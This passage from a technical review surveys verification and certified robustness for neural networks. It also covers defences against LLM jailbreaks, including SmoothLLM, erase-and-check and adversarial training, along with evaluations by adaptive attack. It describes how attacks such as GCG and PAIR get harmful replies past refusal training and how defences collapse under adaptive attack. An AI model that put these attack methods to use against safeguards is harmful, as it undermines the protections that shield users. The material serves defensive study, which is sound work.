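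The bounds become loose in two places. The lowest "cat" score needs h₂ = 0, while the highest "dog" score needs h₂ = 2. Calculating the margin as a single weighted sum removes this conflict and raises the bound to 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The rest of the error comes from the hidden layer. h₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ = 1, and h₂ can reach 2 only if x₂ = −1, but the intervals allow both at once because they bound each unit separately. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

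### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of these dependencies by bounding each hidden unit with straight lines. If z can lie anywhere between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives h ≤ 0.5z + 1. Substituting it for both units, and then writing z₁ and z₂ in terms of the inputs, gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − (0.5z₁ + 1) − (0.5z₂ + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5

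The x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do with intervals. The bound is still negative because the line lies above the ReLU, with a maximum gap of 1 at z = 0. CROWN also needs a line below each ReLU, and this line can have any slope between 0 and 1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as high as possible.

### Exact search by branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases based on the sign of z, the ReLU's input. In each case the ReLU is linear, so it needs no approximation.

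1. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, and this case is proved.
2. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁. With the line for h₂, the margin is at least 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can still fall to −0.5. This case needs another split.
3. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5.
4. If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5.

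Every case now has a positive margin, so the network is robust on the whole set. In a network with more hidden units, the number of cases can double at every split. Tighter bounds help mainly by settling cases before they need splitting.

A verification method is sound if it never produces a false proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. IBP and CROWN are sound but incomplete, while branch and bound can be both sound and complete. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers these and other formal methods. Many verifiers run a gradient attack first because it can quickly find a counterexample.

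### How far verifiers have come

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. It settled 94% of the questions, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%.

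The winner's results on six of the 24 benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Weights | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, weights limited to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 80% |
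| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. In some of the VGG-16 questions, only one pixel can change, so the inputs to most of the network's ReLUs keep a fixed sign. The transformers are tiny, but they contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

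The share solved is also not a certified accuracy, because for the ResNets and transformers the benchmark designers left out images whose robustness a basic linear-bound method could already prove. This partly explains why SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, found only 544 proofs in the whole track.

A perturbation set can be defined by changes such as slant or camera movement instead of a norm limit. One benchmark places a generative network that slants handwritten digits in front of a classifier, and the verifier treats the two as one network. Proving robustness over a range of the generator's settings therefore proves it over a range of slants. Six tools solved all 72 questions in this benchmark. A benchmark on camera movement is less encouraging for practical use, because its sets include shifts of only around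 a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. That benchmark contains almost no pictures with known counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. Smoothing has the same problem. PyRAT does account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer can at least check important results with a second verifier.

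### Training with the whole set

Adversarial training alone does not make a network easy to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255. The network kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove it robust on any of the first 10 test images within 1,000 seconds per image.

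Certified training puts the perturbation set itself into the loss. For each training picture, the software propagates intervals through the network and takes the lowest possible margin over each wrong class. It then calculates the loss as if the network had actually produced those margins. The true worst-case loss lies between two values that the software can calculate:

loss at the point an attack finds ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from the interval bounds

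For the cat-and-dog network, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). An attack that finds the worst point reaches a margin of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The interval bound on the margin is −1.5, which gives a loss of 1.70.

Interval training minimises the upper value. The developer usually starts with a very small ε and increases it over many passes through the data, because starting at full size is unstable. Intervals are the loosest bounds described here, yet Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse networks. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump abruptly as the weights change. Interval training also changes the network so that its own interval bounds become tighter. However, it penalises the network for outputs the network can't produce, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

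Newer methods reduce this penalty by mixing intervals with a PGD attack. SABR runs the attack first, then propagates intervals only over a small box near the point it found. Suppose the attack on the cat-and-dog network ends at (1, 1), and the box covers values from 0.5 to 1 for both inputs. Then h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 0.5, so the margin bound is 0 and the loss is 0.69. MTL-IBP instead takes a weighted average:

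loss = α × interval loss + (1 − α) × attack loss

With α = 0.1, the example gives 0.60. Neither value is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. To get certificates, the developer has to run a verifier on the finished network.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Comparisons between these methods were once unreliable because each paper used its own training schedule and verifier. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the methods under common conditions with careful tuning. Almost all of them beat their published results, and the newer methods' lead shrank considerably.

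The first three rows of the next table are CTBench results. CC-DIST and AD-CERT (the method of Melis and colleagues) add guidance from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The tuned MTL-IBP networks come from a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. SortNet is a specialised network whose design limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes.

| Method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
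|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned (2026) | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Mixing in attacks has added about 10 points of certified accuracy and 16 points of clean accuracy at 2/255, but certified accuracy has barely moved at 8/255. Even SortNet's 40.4% is close to the best figure published by August 2022. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also concludes that progress has stalled at larger perturbations.

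They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings based on test-set results. Networks whose settings were chosen on separate data always did worse on the test set. Performance on new pictures is therefore likely to be somewhat below the published figures.

The accuracy lost for provable robustness is clearest when the networks compared have the same design. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the teacher network used by Melis and colleagues had 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The AD-CERT network had 53.7% and 36.7%, with 35.8% certified. Its clean accuracy was about 20 points lower and its accuracy under attack about 5 points lower, but the verifier could prove robustness for nearly every picture on which the attack failed.

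Verification time limits can also lower the measured certified accuracy. For VNN-COMP, Kaulen trained a wider version of the tuned network at 2/255. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the images after 1,000 seconds each. The true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so the wider network may well be more robust than the narrower one. A longer time limit could narrow this range, but it takes much more computation. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the ranking of the best settings did not change.

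### Networks with a built-in limit

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If L limits the margin between the top class and every rival, the proof is a single division:

certified radius = smallest margin ÷ L

Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid value for L, but according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, this value is usually far too high for ordinary networks. If each of 20 layers overstates its effect by 30%, the product is about 190 times too high, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), so researchers design networks for which the product is close to the exact constant.

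The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its ℓ2 length. The first layer of the cat-and-dog network is such a matrix multiplied by √2, so its constant is √2. The ReLU has a constant of 1, and the final sum −h₁ − h₂ has a constant of √2. The product of these constants is 2 and the margin at (0, 0) is 2.5, so the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. This radius is exact because the margin reaches zero at (1.25, 0). The corners of the earlier perturbation set are 1.41 from (0, 0), so this ℓ2 proof does not cover the whole set. Branch and bound did show that the network is robust across the whole set.

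Until recently, most of these networks had at most a few tens of millions of weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to 2 billion. They update the orthogonal matrices directly in a way that keeps them orthogonal, and they replace attention, which has no simple Lipschitz limit, with an operation that shifts features between neighbouring positions. On CIFAR-10, their 512-million-weight network, trained with additional generated images, has 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). On ImageNet, the largest network they trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

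The CIFAR-10 network also compares well with certified training. An ℓ2 radius of 0.42 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.9/255. At nearly the same limit, 2/255, the tuned MTL-IBP network certifies a share of pictures about 10 percentage points higher, but its clean accuracy is 9 points lower.

### Compared with smoothing

| Method | Work to prove one new input | Chance of a false proof, apart from bugs and rounding |
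|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | About two network runs | None |
| Branch and bound | Seconds to many minutes, sometimes without a result | None |
| Lipschitz network | One network run, which also gives the answer | None |
| Randomised smoothing | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 network runs | Typically up to 0.1% |

The first three methods give the operator an answer from one ordinary run of the network and never abstain. If the proof fails, the operator still gets the answer, but without a guarantee.

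Smoothing is still far ahead on large photographs. With a diffusion denoiser, it certified more than twice as many ImageNet pictures at radius 1.0 as LipNeXt. The gap is small on CIFAR-10, where smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified about as many pictures at radius 0.5 as LipNeXt did at radius 0.42, but had 6 points less clean accuracy. A useful deterministic proof also usually requires a network trained or designed for the purpose.

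An operator who wants a guarantee for each live picture has to compute new bounds every time. Interval and linear bounds are computed for one ε at a time, so *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) repeats the calculation at 14 values between 0 and 16/255 to find how far a proof extends. A Lipschitz network gives the radius directly, which makes it the easiest to use in operation. Branch and bound is too slow for a system that has to respond within a tenth of a second, so the operator can prove answers only afterwards, for example when auditing a day's decisions.

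## Perturbing text for language models

A language model reads its input text, called the prompt, as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful reply anyway. Robustness therefore often means that the model still refuses a harmful request however the user alters it.

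Most methods for perturbing images need to be adapted for text. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, and Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent. Text also has no natural measure of small distance, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes defining a usable and meaningful neighbourhood of a text as an open problem.

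Researchers usually measure changes to text by counting edits. In *CluCERT* (2025), a certified radius of 3 means that changing up to three tokens cannot alter a text classifier's answer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts the characters inserted, deleted or replaced. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has no reason to keep the changes small or hidden.

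The output is harder to check too. Two refusals rarely use the same words, so every test needs a judge, usually a list of phrases or a second model, and judges make mistakes. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model often responded to heavily altered prompts by saying the question made no sense, and several judges count such replies as successful jailbreaks.

### Training on altered prompts and internal representations

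Adversarial training for language models keeps the min-max objective. It searches for an altered prompt that draws out a harmful reply, then trains the model to refuse that prompt. But searching through tokens is slow. GCG, a widely used automated attack, by default queries the model about 256,000 times to produce one altered prompt, according to Robey and colleagues.

A cheaper version perturbs the model's internal numbers. The first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a gradient attack can shift these directly, with far fewer model runs. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) limits the shift to a radius of 0.05. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) adds the change further inside the network. With P for the probability of a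 reply under attack, its two losses are:

attack loss = −log P(harmful reply) − log(1 − P(refusal))

defence loss = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful reply))

The attack changes the internal numbers to lower the first loss, and training changes the weights to lower the second. If the attack raises the probability of the harmful reply to 80% and leaves that of the refusal at 10%, the defence loss is 3.9. When training brings these probabilities to 5% and 90%, the defence loss falls to 0.16. A separate term, calculated without any attack, rewards normal replies to harmless requests. Without this term, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

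The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody can type. The radius also doesn't specify how many words an attacker may add, and a real prompt can lie far outside it.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives more weight to the attacked examples that the model handles worst. It reports substantially lower attack success than earlier embedding methods, with similar computation and a similar loss of usefulness. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model which always opens with a stock refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, although it may not have learned to correct an unsafe reply it has already started. Such a model may also refuse harmless questions, so developers have to measure wrongful refusals separately.

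A defence that performs well in one test can also fail under a stronger one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested PAT, a defence they class as adversarial training, on 50 harmful requests. With PAT, Llama-3-8B refused 96% to 100% of the requests under six attacks prepared against the unprotected model, but none under an attack on the complete protected system.

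Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained the same model on prompts with randomly hidden tokens and took a vote over such prompts at inference. GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The effect on usefulness is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that accuracy on harmless tasks, measured with a set of exam questions called MMLU, fell from 96.5% to 94.1%, but elsewhere it reports 67.9% on MMLU for the same setting.

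### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM needs no training and works with models that the operator can only query:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer, and randomly change a share q of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy, and have a judge mark each reply as harmful or not.
3. Take the majority verdict, and return one of the replies that agree with it.

SmoothLLM works because small changes break the strings that automated attacks add to a prompt. Without a defence, one such attack, GCG, succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, two models from 2023. Both rates fell below 1% when SmoothLLM made more than six copies of each prompt and randomly replaced characters in them. It only halved the success of PAIR, an attack that uses ordinary language, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

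The altered characters also make harmless questions harder to read. With 20 copies and q = 5%, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore uses copies that keep the meaning of the prompt. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) garbles each copy and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. If most copies get an answer instead of a refusal, the system answers the original prompt.

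SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the one for Gaussian smoothing, which assumes nothing about the network. Robey and colleagues assume that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever k or more characters of the added string change. The chance that one perturbed copy gets a safe reply, α, is then the chance that at least k changes land in that string. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies get safe replies. With ten copies, α = 70% is enough for a 95% success rate. If α is only 40%, adding copies makes the defence worse, and the success rate falls from 37% with ten copies to about 3% with 100.

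*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested SmoothLLM's assumption that an attack always fails once k of its characters change, and found that it did not hold on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of GCG attacks fell gradually as more characters changed, and the curve fitted for Llama 2 levels off at 1.3% instead of zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack still works with a probability of at most ε after k changes. In its example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of which the attacker added, and SmoothLLM changes 24. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, a single altered copy of the prompt has about a 93% chance of stopping the attack, and ten copies should stop it more than 99.9% of the time.

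That figure requires ε to hold for each attack, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many attacks. If 5% of attacks survive every change and the rest survive none, the average is 5%, but all of the surviving attacks get through however many copies are used. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes.

### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check puts a filter in front of the language model. It deletes tokens from the prompt in every way the guarantee has to cover, and runs the filter on the original and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt.

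If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags that version, the system must reject the attacked prompt too, whatever the added tokens are. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier they trained for the task.

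The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. These are the numbers for a prompt of 50 tokens in total:

| Procedure | Model runs | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 10, by the language model | Attacks that fit the instability assumption |
| Erase-and-check, end of the prompt | 21, by the filter | Up to 20 tokens added at the end |
| Erase-and-check, one block | 811, by the filter | One block of up to 20 tokens added anywhere |
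| Erase-and-check, scattered tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁴, by the filter | Up to 20 tokens added in any positions |

A 50-token prompt has 50 possible deletions of a single token, 49 of two neighbouring tokens, and so on down to 31 of a block of 20. Including the original prompt, the filter has to check 811 versions. If the deleted tokens can be scattered, it has to check every subset of up to 20 tokens, which would take 3.6 years for one prompt at a million checks per second. In the experiments, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt for up to six scattered tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for a block of up to 20.

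More checks create more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, it would reject 19% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and practically all of them after 811. Real errors overlap, and Kumar and colleagues also trained their DistilBERT filter on shortened harmless prompts. With this filter, the block version of erase-and-check accepted about 98% of harmless prompts. But some wrongful refusals come from the method itself. For example, deleting the end of "How do I kill my neighbour's weeds?" leaves a much more alarming question. Lin and colleagues write that both erase-and-check and SmoothLLM tend to wrongly refuse harmless requests.

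Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions detected more than 90% of attacked prompts, taking about 0.03 seconds per prompt. Checking only a sample gives no certificate, and the attack in that test targeted the filter without accounting for the random deletions.

### Certificates for changed tokens

Later certificates for token changes mostly come from smoothing, which takes a majority vote over copies of the text with tokens hidden or deleted at random. These certificates are limited because a copy stays the same after an attack only if every token the attacker changed is hidden or deleted in it. In the worst case, the model gives the wrong answer on every other copy, so the correct answer is certain to win the vote only if the unchanged copies make up more than half of the total.

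Cheng and colleagues keep 70% of the tokens in their preferred setting. Any one changed token therefore appears in 70% of copies, so if the model complied whenever that token was present, the majority vote would no longer be safe. Their proof derives the correct condition, but their theorem states a looser one. The last column of the table below applies the proof's condition to a 50-token prompt with a unanimous vote.

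| Tokens kept | Accuracy on MMLU | Median certified changes, as reported | Changes the proof can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |

*RS-Del* (2023) derives a similar limit for insertions, deletions and replacements together. Deleting 90% of tokens at random certifies robustness to at most six edits if the decision needs a majority, and a model given only a tenth of a question can rarely answer it. Such certificates therefore suit a filter better than the chatbot itself.

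Chen and colleagues certify a filter and replace the majority with a very low threshold. Their filter flags a prompt if more than about 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. If p is the harmful share before the attack and β the chance of hiding each token, then after d changes

harmful share ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

With p = 100% and β = 10%, at least 1% of copies still look harmful after two changes, and at least 0.01% after four. Five changes can push the share below the threshold. For a filter built on GPT-4o, using a million noisy copies per prompt, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens when the noise hid tokens and 2.02 when it replaced them at random. Raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average radius to zero in a check on six configurations. The low threshold makes false alarms more likely. Chen and colleagues set it using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm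 rate on a separate set of harmless prompts.

### Certificates for conversations, topics and average risk

A model also has to stay safe throughout a conversation. If each turn stays safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation stays safe falls to 60% after ten turns and 36% after 20. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tries to slow this decline. One of its bounds replaces the 95% with the probability that a turn stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. This condition is stricter, so its true worst-case probability cannot be higher, and the bound can look better only if the 95% was a loose estimate. The paper also estimates the new probability by sampling, and its certificate covers only small edits, such as five changed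 characters.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid edit counts altogether. They train a small guide model only on the permitted topic, for example health advice. The main model drafts a reply, and the system accepts it only if the main model does not find it much more likely than the guide does. After T rejected drafts, it abstains. For any reply of n tokens,

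probability of that reply, for every possible prompt ≤ 2ᵏⁿ × T × the guide's probability for it

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so no jailbreak can influence it. If an off-topic reply has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1% under the guide, then with k = 3 and T = 1 the system produces that exact reply with a probability of at most about 10⁻²², whatever the user types. This guarantee covers far more prompts than one based on an edit count, but it bounds the probability of only one wording at a time, and there are far too many off-topic texts to add up their bounds in practice. The guarantee also does not prevent bad advice on the permitted topic.

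Other certificates limit average risk. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the risk of harmful output that holds with a chosen probability. *BEAVER* (2025) proves bounds for individual prompts, then uses 300 sampled prompts per task to estimate how many in the wider population are risky. If none of the 300 were risky, fewer than 1% of prompts in that population would be risky, with 95% confidence. An attacker could still deliberately choose one of those risky prompts.

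### Results under adaptive attack

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than an ordinary one. Chen and colleagues later tested several defences on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with an attack that had full access to the protected system. Refusal rates fell to 0% on all three models with a filter for odd-looking text and with two defences that add safety instructions or examples. On Llama 3, these three defences had achieved refusal rates of 82% to 100% against attacks not adapted to them. Refusal rates remained at 62% to 68% with SmoothLLM and 80% to 88% with random hiding or replacement of tokens.

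Chen and colleagues think the figures for randomised defences are too optimistic, because randomness can prevent an attack from finding weaknesses, as it did in early tests of randomised image classifiers. Random changes can also weaken a model's refusals. Under one attack that was not designed to counter the defence, Vicuna refused 66% of requests without protection but only 16% with random token replacement.

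### Whether narrow guarantees help

Kumar and colleagues argue for certificates because new attacks keep breaking defences that did well in tests. Their guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as these add no more than the stated number of tokens, as existing automated attacks often do. Kezins and colleagues also argue that attack tests are not enough. They drew boxes around the internal representations of known toxic prompts and checked whether three filters would flag every point inside. All three failed this check despite good test scores. Some points in a box may match no real text, and the method cannot turn a failing point back into a prompt.

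The case against these certificates is that people can make the same harmful request in countless ways. Liu and colleagues cite human testers who got past deployed defences more than 70% of the time over several turns, and their own certificate does not cover such changes in meaning. Better mathematics cannot simply widen the radius either, because a filter with a much larger radius would have to flag some harmless requests. Chen and colleagues estimated that, on average, 2.12 tokens can change in a typical short harmful request before it might stop being harmful.

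The objection is decisive if a supplier offers an edit certificate as proof that a chatbot refuses harmful requests. It is weaker against a narrower claim, such as that adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request cannot stop a filter from recognising it if the filter recognises the request on its own. Erase-and-check proves this with 21 filter runs per 50-token prompt, which is few enough runs to use it alongside defences against rewording.

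## Testing with perturbed inputs before release and in operation

Proofs rarely cover a whole specification, so the developer has to test the rest, using attacks where someone might deliberately choose the perturbation and random samples otherwise.

### AutoAttack and what it misses

For a worst-case test, the tester starts by writing down the perturbation set, the test pictures and the exact version of the system, including any step that cleans or rejects inputs. The tester then runs a standard suite of attacks, designs an attack for this system, and looks for signs that the test itself went wrong. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame many misleading robustness results on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their AttackBench runs existing implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions and ranks them, which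 helps testers choose reliable code.

For changes limited in a norm, the usual suite is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool of RobustBench. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to run without any tuning. It combines four attacks:

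1. Auto-PGD takes 100 gradient steps on the usual classification loss. The first steps have size 2ε. At set checkpoints, the software halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, and continues from the best point so far.
2. A second version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine wrong classes.
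4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

A picture counts as robust only if the system still gives the correct answer under all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool the system on 40 of 100 pictures, with 10 pictures in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the system on 70 pictures, so robust accuracy against both is 30%.

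The second loss is there because very large class scores can hide the gradient. Its basic form is

loss = −(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, this is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the model's predictions, and the loss stays at −0.5. The usual loss, however, depends on the class probabilities. After the scaling, the probabilities of the wrong classes are about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

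Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models, at an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255, show why the suite needs different kinds of attack:

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, second loss | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
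| Network with vanishing gradients | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input switches many outputs on or off, so the gradient is unreliable for finding inputs that cause errors. FAB found no errors on this network, while Square Attack found more than any other attack.

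AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the result from a test that took much more computation because it restarted PGD 180 times.

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every system. It doesn't adapt to a system that rejects suspicious inputs, for example, and it doesn't search over rotations or rewordings. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists each model's best known accuracy separately from its AutoAttack result because other attacks sometimes find more errors.

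### Attacks designed for one system

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to design a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. By then, the developers of nearly all new defences had tested them with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

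The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues worked roughly as follows:

1. Read the paper and the code, and guess which component the defence depends on.
2. Attack the whole system, including the steps that prepare the input. If one step has no useful gradient, use a smooth approximation of it or an attack that needs no gradients.
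3. Choose a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.
4. Run plain gradient descent first, and add complexity only if it fails.

Developers often get the third step wrong. Suppose a system rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack must change the label and avoid rejection. Each goal has a score that is positive when the attack achieves it. Maximising the sum of the scores favours a failed attack with scores of 10 and −3 over a successful one with scores of 1 and 1. Maximising the smaller score solves this problem.

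Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. A buyer should therefore ask who designed the attack and how much effort went into it. An attack by the supplier's own team is weak evidence of robustness, because many of the teams behind those thirteen defences had run adaptive attacks themselves and missed the weaknesses.

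More recent re-evaluations have found similar faults, for example in the early tests of diffusion purifiers. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of this literature, cites work that traces gaps in results for TRADES to hidden gradients. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences, but names adversarial training as a method that still holds up in tests.

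### Signs of a faulty test

Robustness results are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and code, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns. Some faults leave visible signs:

| Observation | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| An attack without gradients finds more errors than the gradient attacks | The gradients are hidden or misleading |
| Most entries of the gradient are exactly zero | The class scores are too large for the loss |
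| Accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds steps or restarts | The attack has not converged |
| Accuracy stays above chance when every value may change by 0.5 | The attack does not work, since it could turn every picture grey |
| A saved picture lies outside the perturbation set | The attack code has a bug, and the model looks weaker than it is |

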